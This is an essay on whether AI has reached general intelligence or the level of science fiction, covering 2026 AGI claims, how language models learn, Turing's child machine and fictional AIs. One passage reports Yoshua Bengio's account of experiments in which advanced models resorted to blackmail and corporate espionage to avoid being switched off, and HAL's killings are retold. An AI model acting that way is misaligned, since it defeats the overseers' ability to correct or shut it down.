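# Has AI reached the level of science fiction? The dispute over general intelligence and learning on the fly

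## What is being disputed, and how language models learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Researchers have never agreed on the exact threshold, and that disagreement began to matter on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

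Brockman hedged in other ways too. Fortune (2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays that exchange from the news site The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said the model that crosses the threshold might be the previous one, Astra, or the next one. He is therefore claiming that most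 people's threshold for AGI falls somewhere around now.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, hedged less. On Sunday 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra and promised 400,000 more chips, as The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang also wrote that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He had said much the same about AGI in March to the podcaster Lex Fridman, but he was then answering Fridman's test of whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) called that metric "very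 unusual". By the summer, TechSpot reported, Huang was telling investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the technology, replied to the September post within hours, writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, also complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The complaint is fair, and Huang clearly has a commercial interest in the answer. Without a definition, the claim cannot be checked, but that does not show it is false.

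In an interview for the podcast Sources, released on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Yet at a preview of Astra for customers, he said he expected the model to invent new things in a way that matters, and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). In July he had said on another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. The singularity is a hypothetical point past which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. These statements could be consistent if he thinks the technology is momentous and the label useless. Even so, he dismissed the term within a week of OpenAI's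 president announcing the AGI era.

The claims had grown by the end of the autumn. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, had arrived. He named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post, as El Cronista noted in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while billions of hours of training data have not yet produced a car that can drive itself everywhere. One commenter retorted that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training; NDTV printed both in *AI's Mathematical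 Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun objected to how much experience these systems need before they can do something, and did not address the mathematics. Much of the argument about AGI concerns questions like the one he raised.

### General intelligence and the machines of fiction

Statements like these mix two questions. The first is whether current systems are generally intelligent, which concerns the range and level of their abilities. The answer depends on the definition. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, used a wider standard when he told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody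 found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. OpenAI could meet its Charter definition even if Walsh were right, because most of what eight-year-olds do is not paid work.

The other question is whether current systems match the thinking machines of well-known novels and films. People use this informal standard without saying so. Mint explained Altman's remark about the singularity by referring to Skynet, the murderous network in *The Terminator*. Siegler asked why, if AGI is here, his computer still can't get his mother home from the airport. He probably had in mind the sort of helper that a film character can talk to and then forget about.

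AI could reach general intelligence without reaching the level of science fiction, or the reverse. A system that outperformed people at most paid desk work but began every morning with no memory of the day before would have a good claim to being AGI under the Charter, yet it would be very unlike a fictional robot companion. A comment in the journal *Nature* argued in February 2026 that current models already show more breadth than HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone could accept that and still deny that the models are AGI, because HAL's own abilities were not that broad. LeCun also wrote that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI has caught up with fiction, where many of the machines have bodies, but a weaker one to the claim that AI meets a definition of AGI that mentions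 only cognitive ability.

Memory and learning bear on both questions, but the everyday meanings of those words poorly describe what language models do, so it helps to know how a model gets its abilities.

### Training, weights and the context window

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The calculation uses numbers called weights, many billions of them in a large model. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

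Training sets the network's weights. The developer's software feeds the network a stretch of real text, looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the word that came next, and computes a penalty, −ln *p*. If the network gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7; at 1 it would be zero. The software then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the penalty, and moves it slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, people or programs score the model's answers and its attempts at tasks, such as repairing a piece of code, and the software adjusts the weights in a similar way to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Astra's training run, OpenAI's largest to that date, used more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios.

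When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and copies them onto a great many machines. From then on, nothing that a user types alters them. What the user types goes into the context window, the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added, and it has a limited size. The model computes each new word from the weights and the contents of the window together:

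P(next word | contents of the window; weights)

Apart from chance in how it picks words, a model can therefore behave differently from one day to the next only if someone has changed its weights or its context window contains different text.

The harness is the software around the model that feeds it input, carries out its actions and controls what it retains. It largely determines what is in the context window, and it can greatly affect performance. With the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, depending on whether the harness preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. So a claim that "the AI" learned or forgot something may refer to the model alone or to the model together with its harness.

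### Four things called learning on the fly

In everyday speech, learning on the fly means picking up something new while doing the job. Applied to LLMs, the phrase covers at least four different things, and an example shows how much they differ. Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant built on an LLM, and on Monday an editor teaches it the house style. She pastes in a page of rules: dates as "7 September 2026", "per cent" as two words, clients' names in full. Then she corrects four drafts. In her corrections, she keeps cutting the cheerful opening sentence and moving the price to the top, which the rules don't mention.

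By the fourth draft the assistant gets all of this right, including the unstated preferences. The rules, drafts and corrections are all in the context window, and the weights have not changed since that morning. This is called in-context learning. On Tuesday the assistant will still have the house style if the editor returns to the same conversation, but in a new one it will write as it did before Monday. A month later even the old conversation may be of little use, because other work has filled the window and the harness has had to drop or summarize Monday's text.

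The assistant can also be given external memory in the form of notes. At the end of Monday it writes a file on the house style, and the harness puts that file into the context window at the start of every new conversation. On Tuesday the assistant follows every rule in the file. Whether it still puts the price at the top depends on whether Monday's notes recorded that habit. A month later the file works as well as it did on Tuesday, provided that the harness still loads it and somebody has kept it up to date, but the model itself is no more practised and doesn't remember having read the file before.

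Notes have turned out to be more powerful than many people expected. Brockman told Stratechery that two years ago people thought models would need extremely long context windows, but that a scratchpad and a shorter window "just goes unreasonably far". He also said that OpenAI had spent the year painstakingly writing skills, instructions that show its models how the company does things, and that a number of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better approaches without them. Written advice on how to structure a proposal might become outdated in this way, but a rule about dates would not, because it is arbitrary.

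The firm could instead have a developer train the assistant further overnight on Monday's drafts and corrections, which would change the weights themselves. On Tuesday the assistant would write in house style with no file and an empty window, and it might apply the editor's unstated taste to kinds of document she never edited. The habit should still be there a month later, but later training on other matters can wear it away, and the overnight run may itself have damaged an unrelated skill, such as German. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. Undoing the lesson is also harder than deleting a line from a file, because nobody can easily find "per cent" among billions of weights and remove it. One successful overnight run is also far short of continual learning, which means repeatedly gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training, without losing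 what was there before. A month of working days would take about twenty such runs, each of which has to preserve what the earlier ones taught.

So far the example has involved only one assistant. If the firm runs fifty copies and the overnight training changed the weights of one, the other forty-nine still write cheerful openings on Tuesday. The firm can quickly copy the new weights, or the notes file if it uses notes, to all fifty. A human trainee can't transfer what she has learned to her colleagues this way. But after a month, the fifty copies have learned different things from different editors, and someone has to combine fifty sets of changes, some of which contradict one another. Someone also has to decide whether to share the changes with other customers' copies. If they are shared, a rival firm's assistant gets the house style too, perhaps along with the client names in Monday's drafts.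 Most customers would presumably welcome sharing a general skill, such as a better way of checking a table for errors.

So when one person says that these systems learn on the job and another says that they cannot learn at all, they may both be describing the same assistant correctly. A similar disagreement came up in Brockman's interview. The interviewer suggested that AGI has some connection to ongoing learning, and asked whether writing things down is the end state or whether AGI awaits an LLM that learns continuously. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that the real question is whether the system can learn from you and adapt to your needs. By that standard, the notes file counts as learning if it works well enough. But the house-style example suggests that the detail may matter, because the file and the retrained weights lead to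 the same work on Tuesday when the rules are written down, but the results may differ when the work depends on preferences that nobody put into words.

### Where the views part

Brockman and Huang hold that AGI is here, or as good as here. The *Nature* comment supports them on the breadth of AI's abilities and adds the comparison with science fiction. Their opponents agree that current systems can do a great deal but don't call them AGI. They say a system that stops learning when its training stops is not general, and is not what novels and films led people to expect either. Others doubt that the term is clear enough to settle the dispute. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge Astra against. Altman seemed to hold a similar view, at least on 1 September.

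These views differ on three questions. Have companies that want to announce AGI, or sceptics who keep adding requirements, changed what the term means? Does adaptation inside a context window, as in the editor's Monday session, count as learning? Can AI systems learn lastingly from experience, so that the price would still go at the top a month later with the notes file deleted?

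## What fiction and early researchers led people to expect

The expectation that an intelligent machine would learn is older than the term artificial intelligence. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer plays well if the judge often mistakes it for the person. Turing thought that by the end of the century machines would manage this and people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport (2026) uses the second prediction as an epigraph in *Has AI Succeeded?*.

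### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) ended his paper by asking how anybody could write a program that played the imitation game. He said he would be surprised if it needed more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and he wanted a faster method.

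Turing suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be simple enough to program easily. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, he thought, so the experimenter should teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He likened this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

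Part of the teaching would work by reward and punishment. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. Turing saw that this would be slow, because the amount of information a teacher can convey with only these signals can't exceed the number of signals he gives. His example was a child who had to discover a poem by guessing and was hit for every wrong guess. So he also wanted the machine to take instructions in some language. If the teacher typed "Do your homework now", the machine would store the fact that the teacher had said this, combine it with the stored fact that everything the teacher says is true, and start on its homework. Turing had tried to teach a simple child machine, but he said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

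Turing also asked how a machine can change its rules by learning if those rules already describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are meant to hold only temporarily, and he drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. LLM training fits this description well, because the procedure for adjusting the weights can stay the same throughout while the weights change. Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, as the developers of LLMs largely are.

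Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, told National Geographic that babies learn by interacting with the world, whereas AI systems passively take in huge amounts of information that developers feed them. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) reports her view that this difference may help explain why chatbots so often state falsehoods. Turing, however, said that nobody need be too concerned about the machine's legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs only some form of two-way communication.

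But Turing never said whether the machine would keep learning once it had grown up. He introduced education as a way to obtain an adult mind without writing one by hand. A company that trains a model, freezes its weights and sells it has arguably followed his plan as written. One could object that a mind that can't permanently learn a new colleague's name is not an adult mind, and Turing did remark that a machine can unlearn what it has learned, which suggests that he imagined it as still open to change. Even so, his paper gives much stronger support to the claim that an intelligent machine must have learned than to the claim that it must still be learning.

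### The Dartmouth proposal and the *Life* forecast

Five years later, researchers made learning part of the goal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer on the subject. The study would start from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

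The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes "improve themselves" in the Dartmouth proposal to mean that the machine would learn or evolve. He also quotes its remark that the main obstacle was the inability to write good enough programs, not a lack of machine capacity. Turing had likewise called the problem mainly one of programming. That view seems wrong if LLMs are the machines in question, given how much hardware OpenAI needed to train Astra. The ambition to make machines learn lasted better. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists the capacity to learn from experience among the traits on the field's early agenda, along with reason, problem-solving and creativity. By the Dartmouth standard, a machine that talked and reasoned but learned nothing would be an incomplete success.

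Minsky made some of the boldest forecasts. In 1961, according to American Scientist, he declared that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and might dominate it. His most famous forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, when *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted him as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation.

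The forecast was for 1978 at the latest. When Darrach asked other researchers about it, many thought the timetable somewhat wishful and commonly gave 15 years instead, but all agreed that such a machine would come. Minsky, at least as quoted, expected a machine to start educating itself in earnest once it had reached human level, whereas Turing had expected a long education to come first. So on the *Life* account, a machine of average human intelligence that never began to educate itself in earnest would have been a surprise.

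Darrach may not be a reliable source for the quotation. He calls Turing "Ronald", and his title misspells the name of Shakey, a robot that a team at the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972. Darrach watched Shakey push a ramp to a platform, roll up it and push off a block, and a history of the field by Nils Nilsson, a member of the team, confirms that the robot could do this (Nilsson, 2010). But Darrach also wrote that Shakey, with the right devices and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth. According to Nilsson, the team put dark baseboards between pale walls and pale floors to make seeing as easy as possible for the robot, but its vision was still primitive and full of errors. Shakey took about two minutes to plan six or so actions and could not start a second problem until it had finished the first. This doesn't prove that Darrach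 misquoted Minsky, but it suggests that he was easily impressed.

Shakey did learn, in a modest way. Its planning program might produce a plan containing the step goto((3,7),(8,14)), meaning "go from this spot to that one". A second procedure replaced the particular numbers with variables, giving goto((x1,y1),(x2,y2)), after checking that the plan would still work for any values. The robot stored the general version. In one experiment, the team had Shakey plan a trip to another room to push a box in front of a door. When they put an unexpected obstacle in its way, Shakey found another version of its stored plan that took a different route. This is lasting learning from the machine's own activity, but it resembles the assistant's notes file more than the overnight training, because the robot saved a plan without changing how it planned.

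Darrach was enthusiastic, but he knew that learning was the weak point. He wrote that Shakey could learn by being told facts, solving problems and exploring, but that no computer program could yet browse through a book or watch television "and grow as he goes, as a human being does". Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort on the problem, starting with nursery rhymes. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb she didn't have it for lunch. LLMs have since learned from a great many books, and few would misunderstand the line about the lamb. But developers train that learning into the weights before release. To pass the Darrach test, a program would have to pick up a book on its own and be permanently changed by reading it.

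Minsky continued to think of artificial minds as growing up. He told the science journalist John Horgan that a machine based on a final theory of the mind would "start as a baby and grow up by seeing movies and playing with things", which is very close to what Turing had proposed. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, by Horgan, presents this as one way such a theory could be proved.

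### Machines in novels and films

Darrach wrote that when he first heard the *Life* forecast, he smiled nervously, like a man taken in by "a clever piece of science fiction". Two years earlier, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* had shown audiences a machine with many of the powers Minsky described. HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. It chats with the astronauts, plays chess with one of them, comments on another's drawings and reads their lips when they think it can't hear them. It has cameras all over the ship but no body other than the ship. It also has aims of its own, and when the two astronauts who are awake plan to disconnect it, it kills one of them and three others who are hibernating.

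HAL did most of its learning before the story starts. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL recalls its first instructor and sings a song he taught it while the surviving astronaut pulls out its memory modules. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, engineers use a learning program to grow brains like HAL's, a method that Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good discover in the story's 1980s. HAL therefore resembles Turing's child machine after its education is finished. The plot never requires HAL to learn a new skill during the voyage, so someone who uses HAL as the standard has little reason to object that a model's weights stay fixed after training.

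The ship's computer in *Star Trek* has even less need to learn, and the writers seldom show it getting better at anything. Officers ask it aloud where a colleague is, or tell it to search the records or run an analysis. In the later series it also creates simulated worlds for the crew's recreation. It has no body besides the ship and, in nearly every episode, no aim beyond carrying out the latest order.

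Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is almost the opposite of the ship's computer, which never seems to learn. He has a very strong body, a career and a wish to become more human. Over seven seasons he practises painting, the violin, acting and telling jokes, with mixed results, and he generally retains what he learns from one episode to the next. Viewers saw both kinds of machine, often in the same scene, so a claim that current AI does or doesn't match *Star Trek* is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one.

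In *Terminator 2* (1991), the T-800 is a human-looking killing machine from the future that its former targets have reprogrammed to protect a boy. It tells him that it is a learning computer and learns more with more human contact. He teaches it slang and forbids it to kill, and near the end it says that it now understands why people cry. The machine can learn new behaviour and perhaps new feelings, but it never questions the mission that others gave it.

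In the film *Her* (2013), Samantha is an operating system with a voice but no body, and her lasting learning makes her both lovable and unsuitable as a product. She sorts a lonely man's email, edits his letters and gets a publisher to take them as a book. Soon after they meet, she tells him that her ability to grow through her experiences makes her who she is. She eventually outgrows him. By the end she is talking to more than eight thousand other people at the same time and is in love with several hundred of them, and she leaves with the other operating systems for reasons she can barely explain to him.

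Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is almost entirely about raising artificial minds. A company hires a former zookeeper to bring up "digients", software creatures that start out like toddlers, live in a virtual world and can borrow a robot body to visit the real one. The company sells them as pets, then goes out of business, and most owners lose interest and suspend theirs. A few keep raising theirs for years, and those digients learn to read, make friends and form wishes about their own futures. An owner can copy a digient together with everything it has learned, but someone has to spend years teaching it first. Of all these stories, this one stays closest to Turing's proposal, and it takes seriously a point he mentioned only in passing, that educating the machine would be as much work as educating a human child.

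Fictional AIs differ in whether they are shown learning. Data, the T-800, Samantha and the digients all learn from experience during their stories and retain what they learn without having to reread notes about it. HAL is already fully trained when he appears, and the *Star Trek* computer is simply shown working.

### Whether stories shape what people expect

Writers on AI often claim that fiction has shaped the public's idea of it. Stone writes that HAL planted the idea that machines will become too intelligent and too human-like to control, and that people think about today's AI with such characters in mind. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor of *Wired*, wrote in an April 2025 Taipei Times column that the term AGI probably makes readers think of the voice in *Her* or of Skynet. Both may well be right, but neither offers any measurement of fiction's influence.

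The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) that popular English-language portrayals of AI tend to be either exaggeratedly hopeful or melodramatically gloomy, and that the gap between them and the real technology could distort public debate. The report came out of workshops with researchers at the University of Cambridge. Two of those researchers, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of power over others goes with the fear that the machines will rise up. Cave and Dihal also argue that these stories influence what people want from AI and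 how governments regulate it, but a survey of books and films can't establish that.

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed a nationally representative sample of about a thousand people in the United Kingdom. When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. The researchers also described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, about AI making life easier and making it longer, aroused more excitement than concern. Fiction may have contributed to the robot answers, because AI on screen so often has a metal body, whereas most of the AI in use in 2019 had none. But respondents had also seen robots in factories and in the news, and the survey didn't separate those who had watched *The Terminator* from those who hadn't, so it can't show how much fiction influenced their answers.

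For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid crowd workers to rate paragraphs that mentioned AI in thirty years of *New York Times* articles, beginning in 1986. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period, though worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. The overall optimism suggests that HAL and Skynet did not permanently settle the public's view of AI. But journalists at one American paper are not the public, and a paragraph about losing control may owe as much to an interview with a worried scientist as to any film.

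In May 1967 the trade magazine Electronics (1967) reported on Minsky's work on what he liked to call a "visually controlled manipulator". He and the handful of others in the field generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational science-fiction implications. They evidently believed that the public took its expectations from fiction, though this doesn't show that it did. Later lists included both real and fictional robots. Nilsson mentions that the Robot Hall of Fame admitted Shakey in 2004, along with C-3PO from *Star Wars*, and that *Wired* ranked Shakey fifth among the fifty best robots ever in 2006, with two fictional robots among the four above it.

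Fiction may also affect how AI models behave. Mitchell told Stone that training data includes stories of rogue AI, and that models may begin to play those parts. If she is right, a model that behaves like HAL in a test may be imitating fiction, which makes the test weaker evidence than it seems that engineers have independently built something like HAL.

Whether the public thinks the AI of science fiction has arrived depends partly on how people test it. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, says that an ordinary person who has a friendly conversation with an LLM, and doesn't notice or care that it isn't human, has in effect passed it, while an expert who probes it aggressively for missing features of intelligence fails it. He thinks a time traveller from the distant past would almost certainly take an LLM to be intelligent. He also argues that the name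 AI now covers two projects. One is the scientific attempt to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out, which has not yet succeeded. The other is the attempt to build something that people can talk to, that answers their questions and solves their problems. He says this second project has succeeded, and in that sense "science fiction has become reality".

### The disappointed view and the limits of the yardstick

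Many science fiction fans disagree. The novelist John Scalzi, a former full-time film critic, wrote in 2024 that current AI was less intelligent than a chicken, though with a better vocabulary. His *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI* starts with the search assistant that told people to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day. His main example is C-3PO. In *Star Wars*, enemy soldiers find the robot in a locked closet, and it sends them the wrong way, then invents a need for maintenance so that it can slip away. Scalzi thought Anthropic's Claude might be as polite as C-3PO but would never think of hiding in a closet to deceive anyone unless the tactic was already in its data.

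That example is less convincing now. By the end of 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had told Stone that researchers had run experiments in which advanced models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage to avoid being switched off. Scalzi could invoke his exception and reply, like Mitchell, that the models had read about such tricks. But C-3PO's ruse isn't very original either, and most people have heard of lying before they first lie. If drawing on what it has read disqualifies a machine, it is hard to see what behaviour could satisfy him. He has a stronger case when he says the films promised machines that were never dim-witted, since few screenwriters foresaw a system that can outwit its testers on one occasion and recommend glue on another.

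Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Stone that today's AI tools share little more than a name with the thinking, feeling AIs of science fiction, and that people who see a mind in ChatGPT are imagining it: "There's no 'I' inside of this." The UW Tech Policy Lab summarised the interview in *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Unlike Scalzi's complaint, hers doesn't depend on mistakes that a later model might stop making. A machine could do everything HAL does and Bender could still deny that it was HAL, because she is asking whether it has a mind. That is a reasonable question, but the films can't help answer it, because they show what HAL says and does and leave the audience to imagine the rest.

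Scalzi gives the best reason for not relying too heavily on fiction. He argues that for most of the history of cinema there was no artificial intelligence to copy, so writers modeled their thinking machines on the monsters of literature and legend, most of which were once human or at least human in shape. He traces C-3PO to Frankenstein's monster, and the machines of *The Matrix*, which live off human bodies, to vampires. He compares the Terminator to a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that can't depart from its maker's instruction, and Samantha in *Her* to Galatea, the statue that came to life for the sculptor who loved her. Scalzi concludes that he can't blame an LLM for not being C-3PO, any more than he can blame his Mini for not hovering like the cars in *Star Wars*.

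Stories also need characters who want things, so writers gave their machines wills and personalities that no engineering goal required. In *Star Trek*, the ship's computer is a tool that runs a starship well with no wishes and hardly any personality, while Data has both because the writers needed a character. Chiang thinks people make a similar mistake outside fiction when they fear that AI will turn on humanity in pursuit of its own goals. He told Stone that they are giving the machine the values of a start-up founder, who wants growth at all costs.

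In 1970 Darrach visited psychologists who, like storytellers, wanted machines with personalities and were trying to build them. John Loehlin at the University of Texas had a program called Aldous with three emotions. Love produced a signal to approach, fear to withdraw and anger to attack, and Loehlin could change the program's character by adjusting how strong and how likely each response was. Companies that sell chatbots have a newer motive, because a personality can help sales even if it doesn't make the machine any better at repairing code. ChatGPT talks in the first person and uses emotional language, which Stone says strengthens the impression that it is human, and Bender accuses the industry of making its products seem human-like on purpose.

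Learning can also serve a story's drama, since audiences expect characters to change. That is probably why the T-800 has to find out about crying. But the researchers wanted machines to learn for reasons unrelated to plot. Turing wanted it because writing a billion digits of program by hand would take sixty people fifty years, and the Dartmouth group wanted it because they counted learning as a part of intelligence. Neither reason requires a machine with a will or a personality. The learning machine Turing imagined had no legs and perhaps no eyes, and he said that its rewards and punishments did not presuppose any feelings.

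## The case that science-fiction-level AI is here

Brockman and Huang came late to the claim that AGI has arrived. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, which sells AI models, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared those models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could be programmed to do almost any calculation and is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

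Older AI programs each did one job. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. An LLM could handle almost any topic that people had written about online, converse in dozens of languages and work with images as well as text. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought in-context learning mattered most for generality, because it extended the range of tasks from those the engineers had foreseen to any that a user could describe. For example, a user can explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, and the model can try, although its developers never trained it on that task. Their argument for AGI therefore already depended on learning on the fly, though only the kind that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

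They limited their claim to information tasks that people can do and describe, and whose results people can measure. That excludes greasing a car, which was part of Minsky's forecast in *Life*. They also refused to let critics dictate how an AGI must work internally. They wrote that passing a good test should be enough, and that if a test is too weak, the critics should improve it.

### The argument in *Nature*

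Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the case again in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, with stronger models as evidence. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy. They had discussed the question for about a year, according to Johnson, who described their comment for the University of California.

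Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes this definition. It is ambiguous, because "a human" could mean humanity at its best or one particular person. On the first reading, a system has to match the best number theorists at number theory and the best physicists at physics, which no person has ever done. Chen and colleagues therefore compare AI with individual people, the clearest examples of general intelligence available. Johnson quotes Chen's summary that current LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

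A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on another philosophy blog, thought this comparison too generous. He pointed out that an LLM has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and that a person with the same resources should do at least as well. He compared the claim to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. That is a good reason not to be too impressed, but it concerns how efficiently the machine gets its results, and people who wonder whether an AI like HAL has arrived are usually asking what it can do.

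Chen and colleagues next reject four requirements that people often attach to general intelligence. The system need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It need not be able to do everything, since no person can. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody considers humans less intelligent because they can't. The system also need not work the way a human brain does or be superintelligent. All four points seem right to me about the ordinary meaning of the words, but together they remove many of the ways the claim could turn out false, so the remaining requirements matter a lot.

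On Johnson's account, the remaining criteria are breadth and depth. Breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. A pocket calculator has superhuman depth at arithmetic but no breadth, so it doesn't qualify. They say any exact threshold would be arbitrary and look instead at three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The lowest, which they name after the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level covers gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They claimed in February that the best LLMs had reached the first two levels.

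They add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This is true, since hardly anyone has an olympiad medal. But a medal is stronger evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had pointed out that when someone passes a well-made exam, we assume she can also do a range of related things, whereas developers often tune a model to the exact kind of question on the test. The evidence for a model therefore needs to be broader to support the same conclusion, and it is much broader, because a single LLM can attempt the olympiad, the poem and the tax question.

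The last step is to infer intelligence from performance. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines as we judge people, by conversation and problem-solving, since nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. If you hear scratching behind the wall and the crumbs are gone by morning, you conclude that you have mice, even if you haven't seen one.

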